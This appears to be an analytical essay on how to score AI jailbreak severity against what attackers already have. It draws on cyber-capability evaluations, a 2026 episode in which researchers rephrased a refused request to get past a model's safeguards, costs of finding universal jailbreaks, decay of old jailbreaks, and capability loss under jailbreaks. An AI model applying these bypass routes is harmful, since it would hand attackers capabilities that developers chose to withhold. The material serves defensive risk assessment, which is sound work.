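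Assessors need to measure what an open-weight model can do, which can differ a lot from what it is willing to do. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The model refused most of a set of openly malicious requests, even when CAISI added public jailbreaks, but it never refused on ten exploit-building tasks that stated no malicious purpose. An assessor who tried only the malicious requests would have set the baseline too low.

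The baseline also includes what commercial models will answer without a jailbreak. This part of the baseline can shrink as well as grow, because a developer can tighten its safeguards at any time.

It is much less clear whether assessors should count jailbroken commercial models among the tools attackers already have. Attackers can obtain them. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 0DIN, the bug-bounty programme, had 130 known jailbreaks that worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 that worked on Opus 4.8, and 11 that worked on Fable 5 on the day of its release. 0DIN's business depends on jailbreaks, and these counts don't show how much each one unlocks. The main argument against counting jailbroken models is that developers can fix the jailbreaks. Counting them could also let two developers each play down a jailbreak of their own model by pointing to the other's.

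OpenAI faced this choice in 2025, before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They compared it with three open-weight rivals and a version of OpenAI's o3 that does not refuse requests. They treated this version of o3 as an upper bound on what attackers could get by jailbreaking o3. The retrained gpt-oss was weaker than o3 overall but slightly ahead of the three open-weight rivals in biology.

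Neither comparison was quite fair. Attackers never had a version of o3 that answered everything, so that baseline was probably too high. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival models the same hostile training, and they acknowledge that this underestimates the worst those models could do.

### How the choice changes one score

CAISI's assessment includes results from ExploitBench, a test based on 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch, and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, Opus 4.8 38.1% and GPT-5.5 40.7%. CAISI switched off safeguards such as classifiers on the two American models for this test, so their scores are a rough guide to what they could do after a thorough jailbreak.

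Suppose that in July 2026 somebody reports a confidential jailbreak that unlocks all of Opus 4.8's ability to build exploits. An assessor gives it 2 points for breadth, 3 for ease of weaponization and 0 for discoverability on the Anthropic scale. These points and the capability gain points in the table are invented. The table also uses an assumed ExploitBench score of zero for older tools, although public exploits probably exist for a few of the flaws.

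| What the baseline includes | Best score in the baseline | Lead of the jailbroken Opus 4.8 | Capability gain | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanners and public exploit tools | 0% | 38.1 points | 4 | 9 |
| The same, plus open-weight models | 21.4% | 16.7 points | 2 | 7 |
| The same, plus commercial models used normally | 21.4% to 40.7% | 16.7 points to none | 0 to 2 | 7 at most |
| The same, plus jailbroken commercial models | 40.7% | None | 0 | none (CJS-0) |

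The third row has a range because its value depends on how much exploit work GPT-5.5's safeguards allow in ordinary use. An assessor could narrow the range by running the test on the public version of the model.

The third row is probably the best general choice, since it covers what attackers can get without another jailbreak. The fourth makes sense only when a particular jailbreak of another model is known to work and that model's developer has no fix coming soon. Otherwise the score would depend on a jailbreak that might stop working within a week.

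### The Claude Fable 5 case

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. A complete jailbreak of Fable 5 would therefore have given an attacker something close to Mythos 5.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that Amazon called administration officials on Thursday evening about a report in which its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, the government then called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining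 the threat. A letter imposing export controls followed at about 5:30 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality right away, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The fullest public account of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and served on the Cyber Safety Review Board. Anthropic had privately shared the report with Moussouris and asked for an opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris writes that Amazon's researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused their first request to look for security problems. They got past the refusal with a different request, then took several manual steps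 to turn the output into scripts that test patches. In the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), Moussouris said the report discussed no new vulnerabilities in real code.

Moussouris does not consider this a bypass of the safeguards. Defenders make such requests constantly, and in her view, no developer could block them without making the model worse at repairing software. Anthropic accepts that the technique got past the safeguards, but says it reached only routine defensive work inside the safety margin.

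The government seems to have asked a different question. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the controls would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

Anthropic compared the jailbreak's results with what other models could produce, while the official compared the model behind the safeguards with other models. Anthropic says the technique exposed no "unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities". Its comparison is the right one for scoring a technique that works only on routine tasks. But if the technique was an early sign that the safeguards could also fail on harder tasks, officials had reason to worry even though every result in Amazon's report was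 ordinary.

To support its case, Anthropic tried to reproduce the findings on less capable models. By its account, Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each managed to find the flaws in Amazon's report. All eight models it tested could produce the exploit demonstration: those three, plus Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. In an earlier statement, which the Washington Examiner quoted, the company said other public models could find the vulnerabilities without any bypass, so its baseline included commercial models used normally.

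Anthropic trained a new classifier after Amazon's report, and the requests it blocks go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could identify the same vulnerabilities. This suggests that Anthropic mainly wanted Fable 5's safeguards to work as intended and did not consider the answers dangerous. Moussouris had warned that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders, and the new classifier does flag more coding requests that are harmless.

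Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a statement by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

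### What the replication test can establish

If a small model like Haiku 4.5 can write the same exploit demonstration, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new on that task. Anthropic's result is easy to believe because, by Moussouris's account, the flaws were either already public or deliberately planted. On the CJS scale, the capability gain for the reported findings would be zero or nearly zero.

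However, Anthropic had a stake in the result, and it chose the other models, ran the comparison and judged the results itself. In its announcement, it didn't report how many attempts each model needed or how many false alarms each raised. A model that names the right flaw once in twenty attempts, among dozens of wrong guesses, could be said to "identify" it and still be of little use to an attacker. CAISI tested the strength of Fable 5's safeguards, not the abilities of the weaker models, so its results don't settle this.

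Reproducing a finding is also easier than making it. Anyone who repeats a test knows which code contains a flaw and can recognise the right answer. With public vulnerabilities, the model's training data may even include a description of the flaw. Amazon's researchers had the same advantages, so the comparison is fair for the findings they reported. But neither Amazon's test nor Anthropic's could show whether the technique would help someone find unknown flaws.

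This matters because the strongest models have made the most difference in finding unknown flaws. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic study by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports that users of Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software through the Glasswing programme. A better test would give the jailbroken model and the weaker ones the same unfamiliar code and the same budget, with no hints, and count both real flaws and false alarms.

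Much of the other evidence about the baseline also starts from known flaws. ExploitBench, for example, gives the model the patch. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could attack six recent Firefox releases by studying fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. The computing cost about $1,000. This is good evidence that a jailbreak which only turns patches into exploits now adds little, but much weaker evidence about one that finds new flaws.

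### How far open-weight models trail

In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, on cyber tasks. The estimated gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, reverse engineering and cryptography. AISI sorts them by the experience a person would need:

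- 18 tasks for people with a technical background but little security knowledge
- 25 for apprentices with one to three years of experience
- 19 for practitioners with three to ten years
- 8 for experts with more than ten years

Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well at all four levels as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also a Chinese open-weight model, matched Opus 4.5, which is five months older.

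The higher figure comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In one of them, The Last Ones, the model must carry out a 32-step attack on a company with about 20 machines. AISI thinks a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which had come out nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the result as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. None of them has defenders who respond to an attack.

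At the time, AISI warned that the estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would catch up with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had both made unusually large advances in April. A later AISI test suggests that they did. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with Mythos 5 on three new ranges. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small corporate network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither completed the most difficult range, which two newer OpenAI models had completed. Kimi's small lead is not meaningful with so few runs, but the two models performed similarly on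 these tasks.

| Test | Open-weight model | Comparable closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, older ranges | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Nearly 7 months |
| CAISI, several cyber benchmarks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, new ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights released November 2026) | Mythos 5 (June 2026) | About 5 months |

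Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones is at the upper end of the range. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry finds that GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier on an index of cyber ability. Epoch AI had found an average lag of only four months in general ability since January 2026, so using a lag measured on other subjects may make attackers' existing cyber ability look higher than it is.

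The lag also varies from model to model. In a joint UK and US test in July, the open-weight Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Assessors should therefore use the open-weight model that is best at the task, which may not be the newest or most famous.

The open-weight model that does best on one test may still fail much of another. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and the model completed three of them at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes this as the strongest result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

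### How long a capability gain lasts

A jailbreak that unlocks everything a leading closed model can do gives attackers an advantage until a free model catches up. The clock starts when the closed model comes out, not when somebody finds the jailbreak:

time left ≈ lag of open-weight models − age of the closed model

With a lag of 4 to 7 months, a jailbreak found on release day would keep some capability gain for that long, while one found three months later would keep it for only 1 to 4 months.

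Fable 5 can be used to check the estimated lag of 4 to 7 months, which, counted from 9 June 2026, would end between early October and early January. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Anyone who fully jailbroke Fable 5 in June would have gained abilities close to those of Mythos 5, which no open-weight model could match at the time. By the end of November, the same jailbreak would have added almost nothing to what attackers could already do on tasks like those in AISI's new ranges. Its severity would have fallen as in the Log4Shell example, but the fall took about five months instead of several days and did not require a particular flaw to become public.

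The estimate of how long a jailbreak's capability gain will last is only a rough guide. The gain shrinks gradually as weaker free models become able to do the easier tasks, and it can disappear early if a rival's commercial model starts answering the same requests. It could last longer for finding unknown flaws, since a model can match another at attacking a cyber range (a simulated network used for testing) without being as good at finding those flaws.

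Price also matters, because the CJS draft counts money saved. In AISI's July tests, a full run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Once an open-weight model can do a task, an attacker is unlikely to save money by jailbreaking an expensive closed one.

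### The weakest available model

An attacker who gets a refusal from one model can try another. To measure how much switching could help, FAR.AI, a research non-profit in California, ran several hundred thousand prompts against four commercial models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It estimated what an attacker using FAR.AI's automated toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defines as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field.

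| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $24 for cyberattacks alone, $58 for all the fields tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; over $14,000 |

These figures show how hard it was to find a jailbreak with one particular toolkit, and FAR.AI says that a skilled attacker could do better. They also don't show how capable the models are once jailbroken. A $24 jailbreak of Grok 4.5 belongs in the baseline only for tasks that Grok 4.5 can do. For any given task, the relevant cost is:

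baseline cost = the lowest total of jailbreak cost and running cost among models that can do the task

If assessors count jailbroken models as already available to attackers, and Grok 4.5 can do a task, then a new jailbreak of Fable 5 that does the same thing saves an attacker very little. For harder tasks, the weakest model is no longer a relevant comparison. In July, an attacker seeking Mythos-level help from Fable 5 would have had to spend an estimated $14,000 or more to find a universal jailbreak. By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro needed no jailbreak at all in AISI's tests, and each successful attack on a range cost about $42, as Martin reports. The difference is very large, although the comparison is loose because the first figure covers a one-off search and the second a single attack.

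Open-weight models also refuse much less often. In September 2026, Scale, a company that tests models for AI developers, ran 1,849 human-written prompts about cyber misuse on six models. A separate AI model judged whether each answer was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the leading open-weight model gave such an answer to 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the two lowest were under 1%.

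The open-weight model gave about 814 usable answers, while each of the two best closed models gave fewer than 19. An attacker who switches from one of those to the open-weight model gets at least 40 times as many. Scale's judge did not test whether the answers worked, so they may have been wrong or of poor quality. But the 44% figure probably understates what the open-weight model makes available, because users can remove its refusals. In Fasano and colleagues' simulated tests of GLM-5.3, simple methods got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a reason to stress this weakness, but CAISI had already found that GLM-5.2 did not refuse to build exploits.

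A baseline that includes jailbroken commercial models can also fall. If Grok 4.5's developer fixed its safeguards, attackers would lose a source of help, and a jailbreak of another model that could do the same tasks might become more severe. This applies only to tasks that open-weight models cannot do, because people who have downloaded those models can keep using them.

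## Does a jailbreak technique itself lose force as it ages?

Published jailbreaks tend to work less well on newer models, but only because developers keep working to block them. If a model and its safeguards stay the same, an old jailbreak works as well as it did when it was new. One that still works on a newer, more capable model can become more severe, because it gives users access to greater capabilities.

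### How developers block a known technique

Once a developer learns of a jailbreak, it can train a classifier to recognise the technique, retrain the model to refuse, or ban the accounts that use it. Updating a classifier is usually quicker than retraining the model. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) point out in *JailbreaksOverTime* that retraining a large model is slow and expensive, so the model's refusals are often months behind the latest jailbreaks.

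*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a developer that patches newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours. An attacker who found a universal jailbreak might then get only a few useful answers before it stopped working. Banning the attacker's account makes repeated attempts harder, but the technique still works for everyone else.

### Why a fix differs from a software patch

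A fully patched copy of Log4j is safe from Log4Shell no matter how an attacker rewrites the text, because it no longer acts on instructions in the messages it logs. A jailbreak classifier, by contrast, can only estimate whether a prompt looks like the jailbreaks in its training data. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the US think tank CNAS, explains that better data can help a model distinguish requests it should refuse from requests it should answer, but that no model generalises perfectly.

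| | Software patch | Fix for a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Removes the flaw | Makes the known technique fail more often |
| Reworded attacks | Usually fail too | May get through |
| Who must act | Everyone who runs the software | The developer alone, if it hosts the model |
| Reach | Every product that adopts the repaired code | One developer's models |
| Side effect | Sometimes breaks a feature | Blocks some harmless requests |

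If a classifier blocks 99% of attempts, roughly the rate Anthropic reported after the Amazon case, an attacker would have an even chance of getting through at least once in 69 independent attempts and a 63% chance in 100. But real attempts are not independent. A wording that gets through once may get through every time, so the attacker may need to find only one.

A fix can also become less effective as attackers change their prompts. Piet and colleagues collected 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, dated between February and December 2023, and trained a detector on the first month's prompts. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Weekly retraining cut its miss rate from 4% to 0.3%, with false alarms on 0.1% of harmless prompts. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers knew nothing about the detector, so a determined attacker would probably evade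 it more often.

The developer of a hosted model can protect all its users at once with a fix, whereas Apache had to wait for thousands of organisations to install its Log4j patch. But the fix doesn't protect other companies' models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that every weakness FAR.AI found belonged to a known class of attack that other developers already had defences against. Anyone could find the building blocks of some of these jailbreaks with about fifteen minutes of searching.

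### Old jailbreaks on newer models

The clearest example of a jailbreak still working on a newer model comes from FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model refused every direct request for help with cyberattacks, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. FAR.AI then tried a jailbreak posted on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked 100% of the time without changes and took about 15 minutes of effort. Two other attacks took 45 and 150 minutes and worked 99.6% of the time.

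FAR.AI ran these tests through DeepSeek's own service. The company could still block the jailbreak there, though not on downloaded copies.

Broader tests show more decay. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, rebuilt 30 jailbreaks from papers that appeared between October 2023 and December 2025, and ran all of them on ten models. These are the average success rates on five of the ten:

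| Model | Released | Average success of the 30 jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | April 2025 | 71.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | August 2025 | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 29.5% |

The developer seems to matter more than the date. Qwen3-14B came out almost a year after GPT-4o and was nearly as easy to jailbreak.

The averages also hide large differences between techniques. On GPT-5.1, six of the jailbreaks never worked and one worked 94% of the time. A jailbreak from October 2024, about a year older than the model, still worked 78% of the time. On GPT-OSS-120B, half of the jailbreaks never worked, but one from February 2025 worked 82% of the time.

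These results may exaggerate the effect of age. Researchers publish jailbreaks that work on the models they have. For 28 of the 30 jailbreaks, the representative target that Fang and colleagues took from the original paper was GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Some of the drop on GPT-5.1 could occur because a technique designed for one model transfers badly to another.

In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 11 older jailbreaks on 12 Llama and GPT models and found a similar decline in success on newer models, most clearly within the same family. They counted a jailbreak as successful only if the model understood the harmful request and answered it completely. However, small models sometimes resisted better than large ones because they couldn't follow complicated instructions that a larger model could.

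### How long it takes to find a new jailbreak

When old techniques stop working, attackers have to find new ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. Experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier system and over 7 hours on the later one, roughly 40 times as long.

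Xander Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, explains that the 10-minute result came from a public attack the team already knew, but that they had to develop a new one for the later system. This suggests both that public techniques had lost force and that new ones had become harder to find. Even so, the institute has broken every system it has tested.

Later figures don't show a steady rise:

| Tester and system | Time to find a universal jailbreak |
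|---|---|
| Anthropic's paid testers, older classifiers | 27 hours on average, for the four found |
| Anthropic's paid testers, newer classifier | 100 hours, for the only one found |
| Anthropic's paid testers, production version (January 2026) | None found in over 1,700 hours |
| UK AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Under 6 hours |
| UK AI Security Institute, Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Hours for single exchanges, days for longer agent tasks |

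*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the Anthropic figures, and CNAS reports the last two. In February 2026, between the two sets of tests, the institute developed a powerful automated attack, which CNAS says made jailbreaks easier to find again. The testers also differed in skill, and the 1,700 hours are a combined total for many people. Before that attack, expert testers with automated tools had already found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version of Anthropic's system that Anthropic's paid testers had failed to break completely.

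Most of this evidence concerns biological and chemical weapons, which developers defend most heavily. Davies says the same model might take 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that safeguards are easier to build for subjects with few harmless uses. Cybersecurity has many harmless uses, so old techniques may well last longer there.

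The newest models still fail occasionally. Gray Swan, a company that collects attacks through public contests and tests new models, estimates in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* that a single attempt has a 1.4% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards for chemical misuse and a 2.9% chance for biological misuse. In a November 2026 contest, the rate ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least resistant.

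### How much ability a jailbroken model keeps

A model can stop refusing and still give a useless answer. Huang and colleagues labelled 330 answers in which GPT-4o mini had not refused a jailbroken request. Their reported accuracy figures imply that only 73 (22%) fully answered the harmful question.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave this loss of quality a name and a formula:

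jailbreak tax = (accuracy without the jailbreak − accuracy with it) ÷ accuracy without it

"The Jailbreak Tax" measured how much accuracy models lose when they are jailbroken. Because instructions for a weapon are hard to grade, it used harmless maths and biology questions with known answers, which the models had been made to refuse. The loss ranged from almost nothing to 92%, depending on the jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues found similar variation on Claude Opus 4, whose accuracy on hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack (a 34% loss) and to 32.3% under another (a 56% loss).

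More capable models lose much less. In Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Anthropic researchers applied the same 28 jailbreaks to several Claude models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, they got these results:

| Model | Accuracy without a jailbreak | Average accuracy with one | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | 39.1% | 39% |
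| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% | 56.6% | 24% |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3% | 68.5% | 18% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking effort | 92.4% | 87.3% | 6% |

Across five biology and science tests, the average performance loss from jailbreaking was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at maximum effort. At that setting, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 outscored a Sonnet 4.5 that had not been jailbroken on all five tests.

Most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so they would give an attacker nothing on the protected models today, no matter how good the jailbroken answers were. The important exception is the UK institute's automated attack, which evaded the classifiers in 92–100% of cases on three models. Opus 4.6 at maximum effort lost only about 2% of its accuracy under this attack. Developers therefore can't rely on jailbreaks making a model's answers worse to protect them from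 the strongest attackers.

These were mostly single questions, but a cyberattack usually takes a long series of actions. When Zhu and colleagues tried nine jailbreaks on longer biology tasks with tools, the average loss was 40%, ranging from 1.7% to 75.6%. They call this result preliminary, and an attacker who adapted the jailbreaks more carefully might lose less.

A loss of that size could change a severity score. Opus 4.8's ExploitBench score of 38.1% was measured without safeguards, so it includes no jailbreak tax. A 40% loss would reduce it to 22.9%, barely ahead of GLM-5.2's 21.4%, while a 7.7% loss would leave it at 35.2%, still well ahead. An assessor who wants to measure capability gain should test the model with the jailbreak applied.

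### The same technique on a more capable model

Suppose a public technique works on two generations of a company's model. The newer model has better safeguards, but it is also more capable and loses less quality under the jailbreak. The figures are invented:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the technique gets through | 80% | 40% |
| Tasks the model can do without safeguards, out of 100 | 20 | 60 |
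| Share of that ability left under the jailbreak | 70% | 90% |
| Tasks completed with one attempt each | 11.2 | 21.6 |
| Tasks completed with unlimited attempts | 14 | 54 |

The technique gets through half as often on the newer model but completes almost twice as many tasks. If the attacker can keep trying until each request gets through, it completes nearly four times as many. This is a good reason to combine classifiers with account bans, which limit the number of attempts.

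Whether severity also rises depends on how many of the tasks freely available models can already do. If they could do 5 when the older model came out and 10 when the newer one did, the jailbroken model's lead over them, with one attempt per task, would grow from about 6 tasks to about 12. If they could already do 25 when the newer model came out, the lead would disappear, even though the jailbreak unlocked more tasks than it did on the older model.

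DeepSeek's models come fairly close to this second case. *deepseek v4 thinks different* reports that, in a test of how well models break into simulated systems, V3.2 had made no material progress and V4 was a strong improvement. The old public jailbreak therefore opened up a much more capable model. But V4-Pro alone didn't materially improve on what open-weight models could already do in that test. It did so only when combined with another open-weight model, GLM 5.1, so an assessor who compared V4-Pro with its rivals one at a time would have missed the gain.

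## Can comparison with what is already available hide a growing danger?

Yes, because the comparison measures only how much a jailbreak or model adds to what attackers already have. That amount can stay small while attackers as a whole become far more dangerous. Developers still need the comparison to decide which jailbreak to fix first, but a low score doesn't mean the overall danger is low.

### Why absolute danger is a poor guide

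Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue for measuring marginal risk, using the example of a language model that accurately describes viruses capable of causing a pandemic. That help is dangerous in absolute terms, but anyone can find the same information online. The researchers cite two studies in which a language model did not significantly improve on internet access for this purpose. An assessor who considered only absolute danger would have to call both the model and a search engine serious threats.

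Their method for assessing a misuse risk has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without the model.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds risk which those defences don't cover.
5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt to the new risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

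Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six don't show an added risk by themselves, though being incomplete doesn't make them wrong.

Comparison with what is already available can also show that the added risk is large. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open-weight image models had made it much easier to create sexual images of specific people without their consent. They judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers had long had access to fuzzers and similar tools, and defenders could use the new models too.

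The cybersecurity judgement has held up poorly. It assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. Epoch AI reports that notable organisations published around 2,500 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in July 2026, about five times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Much of this increase probably comes from defenders using AI, as Kapoor and colleagues hoped, but AI this powerful is no longer a small addition to a fuzzer. Kapoor and colleagues had expected such judgements to need revision as models and defences changed.

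Later work mostly keeps the concept but criticizes how people apply it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes the added risk of open-weight models over closed ones as unclear. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai co-wrote with the Chinese social enterprise Concordia AI, notes that most evaluations don't compare models systematically with existing ones. It also discusses a more serious criticism, that increases in risk can each be acceptable but add up to an unacceptable total.

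### Five small steps

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) warn in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that judging each open-weight release against existing models is a "slippery slope" that could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, reaches a similar conclusion.

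Suppose, using invented damage figures, that AI-assisted attacks cause $100 million of damage a year, and that developers may release any open-weight model that raises the damage by less than 15% over what is already available. Five releases that each raise it by 10% would all be allowed, and together they would bring it to about $161 million a year. The growth is exponential because each release is compared with a baseline that includes the earlier increases. Raman and colleagues use a 10% rise on a single measure as an example of a change that is detectable but less than significant.

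| Release | Yearly damage | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $110 million | 10% | 10% |
| Second | $121 million | 10% | 21% |
| Third | $133 million | 10% | 33% |
| Fourth | $146 million | 10% | 46% |
| Fifth | $161 million | 10% | 61% |

Every release passes, and the damage grows by 61%. After 20 such releases it would be 6.7 times the original figure.

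The fifth developer can reasonably argue that nobody can recall the first four models, so holding back the fifth would prevent only about $15 million of damage a year, not $61 million. Society may also have improved its defences since the first release, and a proper marginal assessment takes that into account. Both points are correct, and they make the marginal figure the right one for estimating what a single decision would achieve, but they don't justify a rule that would approve every release in an endless series. The argument is also much weaker if one company made all five releases, because that company created the baseline it is now using to justify the fifth.

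The release of a capable free model can lower jailbreak severity scores while increasing the damage attackers can do. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, attackers got a free model comparable to Fable 5, so a full jailbreak of Fable 5 added less to their capabilities. A company that plotted the average severity of its jailbreaks over the year could see steady improvement while attackers became much stronger.

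### Two developers with the same excuse

Suppose two companies each run a model that can break into corporate networks once somebody jailbreaks it, and no other model can. Attackers with either model would break into the same 1,000 networks, so having both would not help them further.

Added by the first jailbreak = 1,000 − 1,000 = 0

Added by the second jailbreak = 1,000 − 1,000 = 0

Added by both together = 1,000 − 0 = 1,000

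If each company counts the other's jailbroken model as an existing tool, both can report a score of zero without making an arithmetic mistake. If only one company fixes its jailbreak, attackers will switch to the other model and the number of victims will stay the same. But if both companies rely on this argument, neither will fix its jailbreak, even though fixing both would prevent all 1,000 break-ins.

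The simplest solution is to exclude from the baseline any jailbreaks that developers can still fix. Each company then compares its jailbroken model with what attackers can get without a jailbreak, and both find a large capability gain. Anthropic's replication test on Fable 5 avoided this circular comparison because, according to the company, other models could find the flaws without any bypass.

Circularity can also affect what models do in ordinary use. Anthropic expects to allow many searches for flaws that other models can already find. Suppose a rival adopts the same policy, and both companies block a certain kind of search. Each has a reason to keep blocking it as long as the other does. But if one allows it by mistake, the other can allow it too. When the first company notices its mistake, it can point to the second and leave its safeguards as they are, so the policy gives neither company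 a reason to tighten them again.

### What safety frameworks promise about rivals

OpenAI has addressed this problem directly. When it updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, OpenAI wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that the sentence drew criticism. OpenAI attached four conditions. It would:

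- confirm rigorously that the risk landscape had changed
- acknowledge the adjustment in public
- check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

The last condition matters most for circularity. Two companies can't each be more protective than the other, so if both followed OpenAI's rule, they could not keep loosening their safeguards in response to each other. But a third company without that rule could still lower the standard for both. The condition about overall risk is also less strict than it appears if the company measures the increase in risk against a world where the rival's model is already available.

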